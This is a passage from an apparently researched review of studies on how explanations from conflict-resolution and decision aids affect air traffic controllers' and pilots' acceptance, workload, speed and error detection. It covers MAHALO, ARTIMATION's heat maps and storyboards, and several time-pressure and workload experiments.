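The source of the advice did have significant effects, but they differed between countries and conflicts. The table shows which kinds of advice controllers agreed with most, with agreement measured from 0 to 100.

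| | First conflict (68°) | Second conflict (134°) |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | Optimised above personal and group | No overall difference |
| **Sweden** | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |

Personal advice never did significantly better than both group and optimised advice. In the second Italian conflict, the effect of explanation depended on the source of the advice (p = 0.011). Agreement with group advice rose as controllers saw more explanation, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell.

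The results are mixed partly because "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. In Italy, the optimised advice came about 20 seconds into the run and recommended a small turn that would leave 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for more than ten miles. The minimum separation was five miles in both cases.

Controllers' ratings also didn't always match what they did. In the first Swedish conflict, they rated their agreement with optimised and personal advice about equally, but the separation they achieved differed from the advised one by an average of 2.0 miles for optimised advice and 0.7 miles for personal advice. The individual comparisons behind these averages were not significant, but the mismatch is another reason to be cautious about ratings.

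### Whether explanations slowed controllers down

The lack of a significant effect on response time doesn't show that the explanations caused no delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the delay varied between controllers with a standard deviation of four seconds. With 14 or 18 controllers, a simple comparison of two transparency levels would then have less than an 80% chance of detecting an average delay shorter than about three seconds. Westin and colleagues list only the significant effects, so readers can't work out how large a delay would be consistent with their data.

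A three-second delay hardly matters to a controller who has minutes to resolve a conflict and nothing else to do. It matters more when several conflicts occur at once, but MAHALO's controllers never had to divide their attention this way. The simulation also paused after each response while they rated the advice, so anyone who had fallen behind could catch up. The explanations were therefore unlikely to raise workload much in these simulations, even if they would in a busy sector. According to MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* page, the simulator can model wind and delays by pilots, but the project left out some of its features to keep the experiment controlled.

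According to CORDIS, the advice itself may also add work, because the controller still has to think about how to resolve the conflict and also has to read the recommendation and compare it with that plan. The main experiment couldn't measure this extra work because every run included advice.

The researchers also did not measure whether controllers looked at the diagram or read the text. The explanations may have had little effect because controllers ignored them. This is more likely because each controller saw the same two conflicts nine times and may have stopped needing an explanation after the first few.

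### Controllers who preferred a different separation

Controllers differ in how much separation they like to leave beyond the required five miles. In a further analysis of the optimised advice, Westin and colleagues divided the controllers into two equal groups for each conflict. One group had usually left a separation close to the one the advice aimed for, and the other had usually left one farther from it.

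In the first Italian conflict, when controllers saw only the advised heading, those with the more distant preferences agreed with the advice more than the other group did (p = 0.031). With the full explanation, they agreed less than the other group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.094). They also reported understanding the fully explained advice less well than the other group did (p = 0.031).

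When the advice was fully explained in the second Italian conflict, controllers whose preferences were close to the advice mostly left it unchanged, with a median change in separation of zero. The other controllers changed the separation by a median of 2.57 miles (p < 0.001) and were less likely to accept the advice as given (p = 0.014).

The Swedish controllers mostly wanted less separation than the optimised advice offered. In their second conflict, with the full explanation, the group with more distant preferences changed the separation by a median of 3.24 miles, against 1.05 miles for the other group (p = 0.038). With a target of 10.5 miles, this left about seven miles, which was still safe and probably meant a shorter detour. Contrary to the general pattern, the controllers with more distant preferences did not respond less favourably to this conflict's advice as they saw more explanation.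 They already rated the heading as harder to understand and less like their own solution when it was shown without explanation. Perhaps the turn was so late and so wide that they could see the mismatch without one.

Westin and colleagues conclude that controllers whose preferences were far from the advice generally liked it less as more was explained, while the others liked it as much as before or more. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Seven measures, three transparency levels and two conflicts in each country allow 84 comparisons between the groups, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the controllers whose preferences were close to the advice. But only six of the 11 came from the highest transparency level, and four came from the lowest. The researchers compared the groups at each level but didn't test whether the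 gap between them grew with transparency.

The groups were small, with nine controllers each in Italy and seven in Sweden, and controllers with similar preferences were sometimes split between them. In the second Italian conflict, a controller who usually left a separation 1.0 mile from the target would fall in one group, and a controller at 1.1 miles would fall in or very near the other. Such a split makes a real effect harder to detect, so the influence of preferences could also be stronger than these results suggest.

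### Explanations that reveal disagreement

An explanation could make a controller less likely to accept advice. For example, a controller who likes to leave nine miles between aircraft might accept a recommended 15-degree turn because it looks reasonable on the radar screen. If the full explanation shows that the turn aims for 6.6 miles, the controller might add another five degrees instead. The explanation would have failed if the goal were acceptance, but it would have helped the controller make a better-informed choice.

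Westin and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should aim to improve understanding rather than to increase acceptance, so that the controller can decide whether a solution suits the situation. An explanation should help controllers accept good advice and reject bad advice, and when several solutions are safe, which one is good depends partly on the controller.

The argument is convincing, but MAHALO doesn't show that its explanations improved understanding either. Controllers rated their understanding from 1 to 6, and many ratings were near the top even without an explanation. In the second Swedish conflict, the middle half of the ratings for personal and group advice ran from 5 to 6 at every transparency level. For optimised advice, it ran from 3.8 to 6 with the heading alone and from 3 to 5.3 with the full explanation. These ratings also measure whether controllers felt they understood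 the advice, not whether they could predict when it would fail.

The experiment included no deliberately unsafe advice, so disagreements, such as changing a safe separation of 6.6 miles to nine, were about preference rather than error. In terms of the break-even condition, MAHALO offers some evidence that explanations lead controllers to alter good advice more often (*f*), though doing so takes only a few seconds and changes the path slightly. It offers no evidence on whether explanations help controllers catch bad advice (*d*), which is the main reason to have them.

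A written target might help controllers catch some errors. If an aid aimed for four miles by mistake, a controller who read that number would probably notice at once. The written target would not help if the aid were using a false position, as in the Delft experiment with faulty position reports, because the target would still look safe.

### The case for explaining only when needed

The MAHALO team later turned its experience into 20 design guidelines, published in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023). The paper recommends explanations mainly when the controller disagrees with the aid or doesn't understand its advice. The controller could ask for the explanation, or the aid could offer it when it detected a disagreement. When time is short, the paper suggests that the target separation may be enough. Controllers can read this figure quickly and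 compare it with the separation they prefer, so it is a sensible candidate for a short explanation, although MAHALO never tested it without the diagram.

Cocchioni and colleagues also conclude that highly personalised advice with little explanation brings the greatest benefits, because controllers don't need reasons "as long as the system is doing the right thing". The results for personalised advice are too mixed to support such a strong conclusion. Controllers also can't know in advance when the aid is doing the right thing, and they may be least likely to check advice that is familiar.

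For example, a controller might usually resolve a certain kind of crossing by turning one aircraft to the right. If a third aircraft made that turn unsafe, the personal model might still recommend it. An aid that gave explanations only when disagreement was likely would give none here, because the advice matches the controller's usual choice.

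## Heat maps and storyboards in the ARTIMATION controller study

Controllers in the MAHALO simulations often disagreed with safe advice because they preferred another safe solution. In such cases, an aid could show the other solutions it considered. The European research project ARTIMATION built displays that do this and tested them with 21 participants in Toulouse. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the tests ran from July to October 2022.

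Three papers cover the results. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) gives early ratings from nine experienced controllers. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) covers all the participants and reports that they mostly preferred no explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same people were more willing to use the aid with an explanation, and that their brain activity indicated less effort.

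### How the aid finds a solution

The aid uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that improves a collection of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate is a complete set of paths for the aircraft in a conflict, some with added turns and some unchanged. A round goes like this:

1. Score every candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are, and how many orders the controller would have to give.
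2. Keep mostly the best candidates, plus some weaker ones so that the search keeps exploring.
3. Combine parts of these candidates and make random changes to them, which produces the next collection.

The aid recommends the best candidate after many rounds of search. One illustration shows 1,000 rounds for a 50-aircraft conflict. The researchers built the explanations from data produced during the search.

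### Three ways to show the same solution

The bare solution, which the researchers call the "Black Box", shows each aircraft's path in its own colour, numbered orders at the points where aircraft should turn, and the smallest predicted distance between the aircraft. Because this predicted outcome already explains the solution a little, the experiment compares a very short explanation with two longer ones.

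The heat map adds green and red areas to the bare solution. The software creates these areas by overlaying the paths that the algorithm tried and blurring them together. Green marks paths that keep the aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red marks paths that bring them closer. A controller can see that one aircraft may go straight or left while another has to turn left. The point where green changes to red also shows how long the controller can delay the turn.

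Delft's solution space diagram looks similar, but it calculates every heading and speed that would cause a conflict. The heat map covers only the paths that the search tested, so an area without colour on it could be safe.

The heat map also merges solutions that involve several aircraft, which can make it ambiguous. In a made-up example, two aircraft can each go straight or turn, and they stay apart only if exactly one of them turns. Each of the four paths then belongs to one safe combination and one unsafe combination, so the map shows each path in both green and red. Cartocci and colleagues explain that an aircraft can fly through such an overlap if the other changes course enough. The controller has to work out which combinations are safe.

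The storyboard is a series of pictures showing where the aircraft will be as each order takes effect. It can include a less efficient alternative. It also has a "limit solution", which shows what the controller would have to do after waiting, with the aircraft passing close to the minimum separation. This helps the controller judge how much time is left to act, but the controller has to study several pictures.

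### What the participants did

The 11 experienced participants had worked as controllers for 15 years on average. Seven were instructors at ENAC, the French civil aviation school where the study took place, and four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. Two of the 11 had never controlled en-route traffic, the kind used in the experiment. The ten students, also from ENAC, were about to leave for their first control centre.

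The researchers took a 2016 traffic recording, set in a fictional training sector, and altered it to create easy and hard conflicts. For each conflict, participants did four things:

1. They watched a 45-second video of the traffic.
2. They studied one of the three displays for up to 60 seconds, and could move on after 30.
3. They drew the solution they wanted to use.
4. They rated how well they understood the aid's solution and said whether they agreed with it.

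Each participant saw every display with three conflicts, the first for practice, then rated that display on qualities such as ease of use and trust. The researchers varied the order of the displays and which conflicts appeared with each one. Participants wore scalp electrodes.

### Why most participants preferred the bare solution

In interviews afterwards, all 11 experienced controllers preferred the bare solution, though one also liked the idea of the heat map. They said the bare solution was simpler and, above all, let them decide faster. Six students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues say elsewhere in the 2024 paper that students generally favoured the heat map. That seems to refer to its visual appeal, since those counts are for the display students would want to use.

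The questionnaire results were consistent with the interviews. Participants rated the bare solution as more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001), and they understood its advice better than the storyboard's (p = 0.030). Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

The 2024 paper also includes tables of average ratings, but these cover only the nine experienced controllers from the 2022 paper. Arithmetic confirms this, because nine whole-number ratings can average 4.56 (41 ÷ 9) and 21 cannot. The table below uses the 2022 figures, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

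| Average rating by nine experienced controllers | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflict) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflict) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the aid proposed it (easy conflict) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the aid proposed it (hard conflict) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
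| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| It would let me solve conflicts faster | 3.22 | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| I would like to use it in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

The third and fourth rows show the most discouraging results for the explanations. The explanations were meant to show why the aid had chosen a solution, but the controllers felt they understood this no better with them than without them. All three displays also scored the same in hard conflicts, where explanations should have helped most.

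The controllers' main argument for the bare solution was speed, but its average rating on the question about speed was only 0.11 higher than the heat map's. With nine controllers, that difference is equivalent to one of them changing a rating by one point.

In 2022, Hurter and colleagues concluded that explanations raised trust and situation awareness without making decisions less efficient. The ratings only weakly support this. Across nine people, the heat map scored a total of three points higher than the bare solution for confidence and one point higher for situation awareness. The researchers did not measure decision efficiency.

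#### Complaints about the explanations

One controller said that controllers "have one second to understand the proposal by a tool", which is surely an exaggeration for en-route traffic. Several other complaints were about clutter, because the coloured zones covered information on the radar picture and made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. Red was a poor choice because controllers read it as a call for immediate action. Some worried that the storyboard would cause tunnel vision, so that a controller studying one conflict would fall behind on the rest of the traffic.

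A designer could fix the colours fairly easily. A harder problem is that controllers saw most use for the aid in conflicts between three or more aircraft, but found the heat map and storyboard less useful in complex situations. More aircraft add coloured zones and lengthen the storyboards, much as they add triangles to Delft's diagram. Controllers saw more use for the explanations in training and planning.

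The explanations also left out the algorithm's criteria for choosing between safe paths, which experienced controllers wanted to know. The heat map shows only which paths are safe. These controllers often spread a change over several aircraft so that no single flight suffers too much, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft, presumably because it penalises each order. A short note saying that the algorithm tries to minimise the number of orders might have explained these disagreements better.

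Part of the same group has since moved towards shorter explanations. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant called CODA that briefly explains its actions. CODA takes over only non-critical tasks and leaves conflict resolution to the controller.

### Experienced controllers and students

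Students were more positive than the experienced controllers about almost everything, including understanding (p = 0.018), trust (p = 0.009) and acceptability (p < 0.001), and they thought the aid would improve their performance more.

The evidence that the two groups preferred different displays is weaker. The experienced controllers rated the bare solution significantly more acceptable than either alternative, while the students' ratings showed no significant differences. But with only ten students, the study could easily have missed a real preference. The interviews provide somewhat better evidence of a difference, since all 11 experienced controllers chose the bare solution, compared with six of the ten students (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.035).

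Students who liked the heat map said it left them free to find their own solution. They could also use the green areas to allow for things the aid might not account for, such as turbulence. Delft's researchers hoped displays of safe options would have the same benefit. But some students said the map took longer to read when the conflict was complex.

The interviews suggest that experienced controllers and students used the advice differently. Experienced controllers worked out their own solution and expected the aid's to be better. Students gave the two solutions about equal weight and began to doubt their own more often than experienced controllers did when the aid's was different, which helps only if the aid's solution is better.

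Factors other than experience may also explain the difference. The bare solution resembled tools that the experienced controllers already used, and these controllers had little training with the new displays. The students were rating software that their own school had helped to develop, which may have made them less willing to criticize it.

### Lower brain-measured workload with the heat map

Cartocci and colleagues compared only the bare solution and the heat map. Their workload index divides the strength of the theta rhythm at the front of the head by the strength of the alpha rhythm further back. Theta tends to rise and alpha to fall with mental effort, so a higher index suggests more effort.

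The index differed significantly between the displays (F(1,19) = 5.22, p = 0.034), and the researchers report that it was lower with the heat map. The effect was about the same for students and experienced controllers. The display accounted for 1.6% of the total variation in the index, most of which came from differences between people. It accounted for about 22% of the variation within each person, which is the more relevant figure here.

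The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The 2024 analysis used two conflicts per display, but the 2026 analysis used one, and the 2026 paper does not state whether it was easy or hard. Cartocci and colleagues also tested the display's effect on four outcomes. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither the workload result nor the result for willingness to use the aid (p = 0.048) meets that threshold.

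#### What lower effort could mean

The researchers think that the heat map made the advice clearer and so reduced controllers' work. That is plausible, since a controller who sees a green area around a path doesn't have to imagine how the traffic will develop. But a controller who gave up on the coloured zones and waited for the 30 seconds to pass might also show less effort, in which case the lower index would mean that the explanation was ignored. Eye tracking could help distinguish these possibilities, but neither paper reports eye-tracking data for these participants.

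The index also measures how hard someone is working at a given time, not their total effort. Suppose a controller studies the bare solution for 30 seconds at 10 units of effort per second and the heat map for 50 seconds at 8. The heat map would take less effort per second but more in total, 400 units instead of 300. Participants could spend 30 to 60 seconds on each display, so such a difference was possible.

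Participants could therefore have a lower workload and still prefer the bare solution. They were judging whether they would want the display in a busy sector, while the electrodes recorded their effort on a single conflict with nothing else to do.

#### A second brain measure

Both papers also use an "approach–withdrawal" index, the difference in alpha rhythm between the right and left sides of the forehead, as a sign of whether someone is drawn to what they see. In the 2024 analysis, students scored highest with the heat map. Experienced controllers scored higher with the storyboard than with the bare solution, although they preferred the bare solution and liked the storyboard's interface least. None of these differences was significant.

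Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index measures an instinctive reaction, while the ratings reflect longer thought about how the display would work in practice. If so, a designer should probably give the ratings more weight, because a controller may enjoy looking at a display that is too slow to use.

The choice of measure matters because ARTIMATION also developed a system that adjusts the transparency level to the operator's brain activity. According to CORDIS, it responds to workload, stress and acceptability. A system that relied on the approach–withdrawal index might show experienced controllers the storyboard when they would prefer the solution alone.

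### The contradiction about willingness to use the aid

The two papers' results on willingness to use the aid are harder to reconcile. Both papers describe the same 21 people and combine the same two ratings, for wanting to use the tool in the future and for liking the interface. The 2024 paper reports higher ratings for the bare solution, and the 2026 paper for the heat map. The different number of conflicts can't easily explain this, because participants gave these ratings once per display, not after each conflict.

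The 2026 result comes from an F-test, which gives the same value whichever display scored higher. The paper's text and tables don't include the averages, which appear only in a plot. But the other published numbers suggest that the bare solution scored higher:

1. The nine experienced controllers in the 2022 paper rated the bare solution 1.0 point higher than the heat map on the two questions combined, or nine points in total.
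2. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two remaining experienced controllers could have favoured the heat map by at most four points each. That makes eight points, so the group of 11 must still have favoured the bare solution.
3. If students had favoured the heat map on average, the 2026 analysis would have found a stronger effect for the interaction between display and experience than for the display itself. It found a much weaker one (F = 0.66 against 4.45), so both groups favoured the same display.

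By this reasoning, the 2026 paper has the result backwards, assuming that the nine controllers are among the 11 and that both papers used their ratings unchanged. The plotted averages would be the quickest check, and Cartocci and colleagues say the data are available in the project's online repository. They also report in their own summary of the interviews that experienced controllers favoured the bare solution.

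The workload result can't be checked in the same way because the 2024 paper doesn't report the workload index. If someone had swapped the labels of the two displays throughout the 2026 analysis, the workload result would also be backwards. Such a swap seems unlikely, since the students' approach–withdrawal index points towards the heat map in both papers. The lower workload finding may therefore be right even if the greater willingness finding is wrong, but it needs a replication with more conflicts.

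### Why the study can't settle speed or error detection

Participants had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds, so someone who understood the bare solution in five seconds and needed 25 for the heat map would have spent the same time on both. The study therefore can't test the controllers' main claim, that the bare solution is faster. The researchers could have compared how soon people moved on after the first 30 seconds, but they don't report this comparison, which would also miss any delay that fell within those 30 seconds.

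The fixed viewing time also removed most of the disadvantage of a display that is slow to read. Participants had one conflict to solve and no other traffic to manage, so they couldn't fall behind while reading. In 2022, controllers told Hurter and colleagues that the simulation was not realistic enough to show how the tools would affect their work.

The study also didn't test error detection, because the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice. Most participants thought the aid's solutions were good, and when they disagreed it was often because they had a different solution in mind. The study can't show whether the heat map would have helped them notice an unsafe path, or whether its green areas would have reassured them about one. A false aircraft position, for example, would corrupt both the green areas and the recommendation, as it did with Delft's diagram.

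Cartocci and colleagues suggest that heat maps could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors. Hurter and colleagues report a strong correlation between acceptance and "human performance", but the performance scores were participants' own ratings of the displays. The correlation therefore shows only that people who liked a display also said it would help them.

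None of the three papers compares the solutions participants drew with the aid's solutions. That comparison could have provided some of the missing evidence about how often people followed the advice, and whether students did so more often than experienced controllers. But participants drew their solutions only after seeing the aid's, so a match could mean either that they copied it or that they would have chosen it anyway. Having them also draw a solution before the display appeared would have shown which it was.

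## Measured costs in seconds, workload and attention

The ARTIMATION study couldn't test the controllers' complaint that explanations would slow them down. Other researchers have more directly measured the time, workload and attention that explanations require by giving people a second task, shortening the deadline or recording brain activity. Most of their participants were not pilots or controllers.

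### Text and graphics in air combat

Some early experiments on explanation displays concerned fighter pilots, who have little time to read. *Explanatory tool for decision support on data-fused panoramic cockpit displays* (Coxell, Shorter and colleagues, 1995) tested displays that explained a threat without recommending a response. The basic version showed the type, speed and direction of each hostile aircraft. Three fuller versions also showed where each aircraft's missiles could reach and how likely they were to succeed, as text, graphics or both.

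In one experiment, participants picked out the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft. Those with low trust in the display made fewer correct decisions than those with high trust, and the gap was largest when the explanation was text alone. In the other experiment, participants judged whether the explanation for a single aircraft was right, and they failed to identify the wrong text explanations. This may be because a sentence about a missile's range gives readers little to check, whereas they can compare a drawn zone with the aircraft's position on the same screen.

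Participants remembered the hostile aircraft less well when the display explained the threat than when it showed only the basic facts. The explanations apparently took attention away from the aircraft they described, which matters to a pilot who has to keep track of a second aircraft while dealing with the first. A memory test can't measure how many seconds the explanations took to read.

Bunting, Selcon and colleagues (1997), in *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, tested three displays with military pilots who fought each other at long range in a simulator. One display showed the zones in which each side's missiles would succeed, one showed only the enemy's zones, and one showed neither. Pilots attacked best when they saw both sides' zones and evaded best when they saw only the enemy's.

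Participants also understood the situation best with both sets of zones, so better understanding did not mean better evasion. A pilot evading a missile mainly needs to know where the enemy's weapons can reach, and the pilot's own zone is probably just clutter. If so, no single transparency level suits a whole engagement.

### Graded alerts and the task of flying

An explanation can also harm a task unrelated to the advice. Wickens and Colcombe measured this with student pilots at the University of Illinois in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). The students used a joystick to keep a moving cursor inside a target box, which stood in for flying. They also watched a small traffic display in the corner of the screen, where a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. They had to click on any aircraft that was going to pass within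 three miles, as about half were. An alert warned them of these conflicts, but it was wrong about a quarter of the aircraft.

One version of the alert either stayed silent or warned of a conflict. The other added a milder warning for aircraft that would pass at about three or four miles, close to the limit. The milder warning was either an amber border on the traffic display instead of a red one, or a voice saying "traffic" instead of "conflict". This graded alert is a very simple explanation display, because it shows how certain the warning is. The researchers expected it to interfere less with flying, since pilots could put off checking the milder warnings.

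In the first experiment, with 12 students, tracking error was 7% higher with the graded alert (282 against 265, p < 0.05), and most of the increase came from the visual version. The students were no better with it at telling conflicts from harmless traffic. They responded faster with the graded alert when the tracking was easy, but slower when it was hard.

The number of warnings may explain some of this. In a run of about 80 aircraft, the simple alert went off 46 times and the graded one 58 times. Of the 21 milder warnings, 10 were real conflicts. The students could therefore learn almost nothing from an amber border about how to decide, and they still had to look away from the flying task to find out.

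In the second experiment, 12 other students used an alert that missed fewer conflicts but gave more false alarms. This time the graded version had no significant effect on tracking. But when tracking was hard, the graded version made the students less accurate at detecting conflicts (p = 0.05), and the visual version slowed their responses.

The change in the alert's threshold seemed to matter more than the grading. Tracking error was 11% lower in the second experiment than in the first, and the students detected conflicts much more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that students who could rely on the alert to catch conflicts spent less time watching the traffic themselves. But they couldn't fully explain the gain in accuracy, and each experiment used different students. Conflicts also occurred about every 20 seconds, far more often than in real flight, and steering a cursor only roughly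 imitates flying.

#### Experienced aviators with four tasks at once

A US Army experiment supports the idea that explanations burden operators more when they are busy. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flying hours. The aviators responded to warning lights, changed radio settings, tracked a target and balanced fuel tanks at the same time. A software assistant took over one of these tasks when it predicted the aviator's workload would be too high. In half the sessions, the display showed what the assistant was doing and why.

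Vogl and colleagues measured workload with ratings, task performance, heart activity and eye tracking. Workload was higher when the display gave reasons (p = 0.002, η² = 0.35, a large effect). The aviators also understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen next (p = 0.005). Their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly (p = 0.098). The researchers had expected the reasons to reduce workload and improve understanding. They recommend leaving the reasons off by default in demanding Army flying, and showing them on request or in selected phases of flight.

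The assistant mainly shared out work instead of recommending solutions, and the experiment didn't test whether reasons help aviators catch wrong advice. The tasks were also much simpler than real flying. Still, this is fairly strong evidence that an explanation can overload experienced aviators and reduce their understanding of everything else.

#### Spoken explanations

A designer might have the aid speak so that the pilot doesn't have to look at it. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, the students detected conflicts much better with spoken alerts than with visual ones, and the spoken alerts had no effect on tracking. In the second experiment, which had more false alarms, the spoken alerts seemed to disrupt tracking slightly (p < 0.10).

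Saunders and colleagues had four professional pilots try an assistant for engine failures and pilot incapacitation that gave explanations in several forms. The pilots disliked the spoken narration, mainly because it could drown out important audio prompts and delay urgent flight tasks. This is the opinion of only four people, but the problem is real because pilots already have to listen for warnings and air traffic control.

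### Shorter deadlines

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) varied time pressure by giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The participants supervised uncrewed vehicles. An aid recommended which vehicle to send on each mission, and they could accept or reject its advice.

When participants had 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. A fuller explanation improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure affects how people process even a very clear explanation. In a larger experiment on the same kind of task, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), the improvement came more from accepting right advice than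 from rejecting wrong advice.

#### Errors that the explanation made visible

In that larger experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, with a 25-second limit per mission. They chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, while allowing for conditions such as rain. The aid's recommendation was right 75% of the time.

In half of the missions, students saw bar charts showing how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores. When the aid made a mistake, it had either left out a relevant condition or used the wrong number for it, and a student could find the error by comparing the charts with the map. In the Hanover diversion, by contrast, the missing factor appeared nowhere on the screen.

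The researchers also divided the students into two groups, only one of which saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The table shows the effect of the charts in each group, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Effect of adding the charts | Without confidence information | With confidence information |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting right advice | 0.70 more often | 0.57 more often |
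| Rejecting wrong advice | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Telling right advice from wrong overall | 0.39 better | 0.32 better |
| Time for correct decisions | 0.42 faster | No significant effect |
| Rated workload | 0.16 lower | 0.20 lower |
| Rated trust | 0.34 higher | No significant effect |

The charts therefore did not add time or workload, and they reduced under-reliance. But they did not improve error detection, even though each student saw about 25 wrong recommendations with charts that contained the evidence against them. In the break-even condition, *d* was close to zero and the whole benefit came from a negative *f*. That is a good result for an aid whose errors do little harm, but it is much less useful where a single accepted error could cause a collision.

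#### What the confidence information did

The students knew that the aid's two confidence levels, "highly confident" and "somewhat confident", meant 90% and 60%. When the level was "somewhat confident", they took longer and rejected more of the aid's advice, both correct and incorrect. These effects cancelled out, and the group with confidence information did no better overall than the group without it.

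This seems to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's finding that a confidence trend helped pilots in icing. But the researchers point out a difference between the two aids. The icing aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence and only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence, so pilots could do well by rejecting every low-confidence message, and some reported doing this. If an aid is right 60% of the time when it shows low confidence, rejecting those messages would make decisions worse unless the operator's own judgment is more accurate than that. Pilots may therefore benefit less from an aid whose low-confidence advice is usually right than they did in the icing experiment.

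#### Checking less when the stakes are high

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) describes an experiment in which people could check an automated aid's advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. When a decision was high-risk, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice, took longer and reported a higher workload.

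A fuller explanation reduced the checking and eliminated the extra time people spent on high-risk decisions, but it did not make decisions more accurate. Pilots using NASA's diversion planner also checked less once they saw a probability of success. The time saving is welcome if people used the explanation instead of the calculator to check, but more worrying if the extra seconds had helped them catch errors in high-risk decisions.

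#### What these results mean for pilots and controllers

None of these participants worked as pilots or controllers in the experiments, and it's hard to say whether professionals would do better or worse. The 131 students had 20 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions before using the aid. A controller with 15 years' experience often recognises a conflict quickly and may have a solution in mind before reading anything, which leaves more time for checking. But a controller has other traffic to watch, while the students had one decision at a time.

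The deadlines are similar to those in some air traffic control experiments, such as 15 seconds in MUFASA and 30 seconds in the Delft study of faulty positions. They are much longer than the five seconds within which a pilot should start responding to a TCAS advisory. If explanations could not offset the pressure of a 12-second limit, they are unlikely to offset the pressure of a five-second limit.

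### Difficult decisions and brain activity

An operator may also be short of mental capacity rather than time. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify objects in 240 blurred or noisy images with help from an aid that was right 80% of the time. For each image, participants had six seconds to choose an answer alone, then saw the aid's answer and had another six seconds to make a final choice. In half the trials, a heat map showed which parts of the image had influenced the aid.

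The researchers analysed data from 34 people. They measured mental effort during the first choice with scalp electrodes, using much the same index as the ARTIMATION study, and sorted each person's decisions into low and high workload. When workload was low, people with the aid were more accurate than either the people or the aid alone. When it was high, they were less accurate than the aid alone, mainly because they followed more of its wrong answers. The odds of resisting wrong advice were about ten times lower, so someone who resisted it 80% of the time on easy images would resist it only about 29% of the time on hard ones.

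The heat maps had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy at either level of workload. Under high workload, the accuracy result is compatible with anything from a very slight loss to a modest gain (odds ratio 1.14, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.36). The evidence on reliance is harder to assess because the paper gives identical statistics for the heat maps' effect on two different measures, and at least one set is probably a copying error.

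Zhang and colleagues think heat maps of this kind are a poor way to reveal errors, since the highlighted area often looks sensible even when the aid is wrong. But students in the vehicle experiment overlooked errors that the charts did reveal, which suggests that this weakness is not the only obstacle to catching errors.

The high workload in this experiment came from the difficulty of the image. People who can't tell what an image shows have little reason to reject the aid's answer. A controller might find a conflict easy to judge but still be overloaded by the rest of the sector, and the experiment doesn't show whether that kind of workload has the same effect. The experiment does suggest that an explanation is least likely to help with the decisions for which people most want an aid. Zhang and Reicherts report the same pattern from a second study with a different task. In both studies,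 people relied on advice appropriately when decisions were easy and over-relied on it when they were hard.

### Fast advice and accurate advice

More accurate advice can take longer to produce, which also leaves less time to decide. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared two aids in a virtual-reality drone task with 17 participants. The participants flew over a dark landscape and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. One aid responded immediately and was right 78% of the time. The other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. Both showed only a coloured marker, with no explanation.

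| Participants' accuracy | Immediate advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| When the aid was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| When the aid was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Overall, calculated from the rows above | 79% | 87% |

The delay was worthwhile in this task. About half of the overall difference in accuracy arose because the slower aid was right more often. If the immediate aid had been right 90% of the time and people had responded to it in the same way, their overall accuracy would have been about 83%. The rest arose because people made better decisions with the slower aid, especially when it was wrong.

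Baker and colleagues think this is because people had time to form their own view before the advice appeared. That is plausible, particularly since people usually follow a more reliable aid more readily, and so would have accepted more of its errors. But the two aids differed in both speed and accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the delay. The paper also describes its design inconsistently, with poor visibility throughout in one place and a low workload in half of the blocks in another. The result needs a repeat with equally accurate aids.

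The benefit also depends on the deadline. A 1.6-second delay barely fits within a 2.5-second limit. With a two-second limit, many people would probably have had to answer before they could use the advice.

### What the reviews and meta-analyses found

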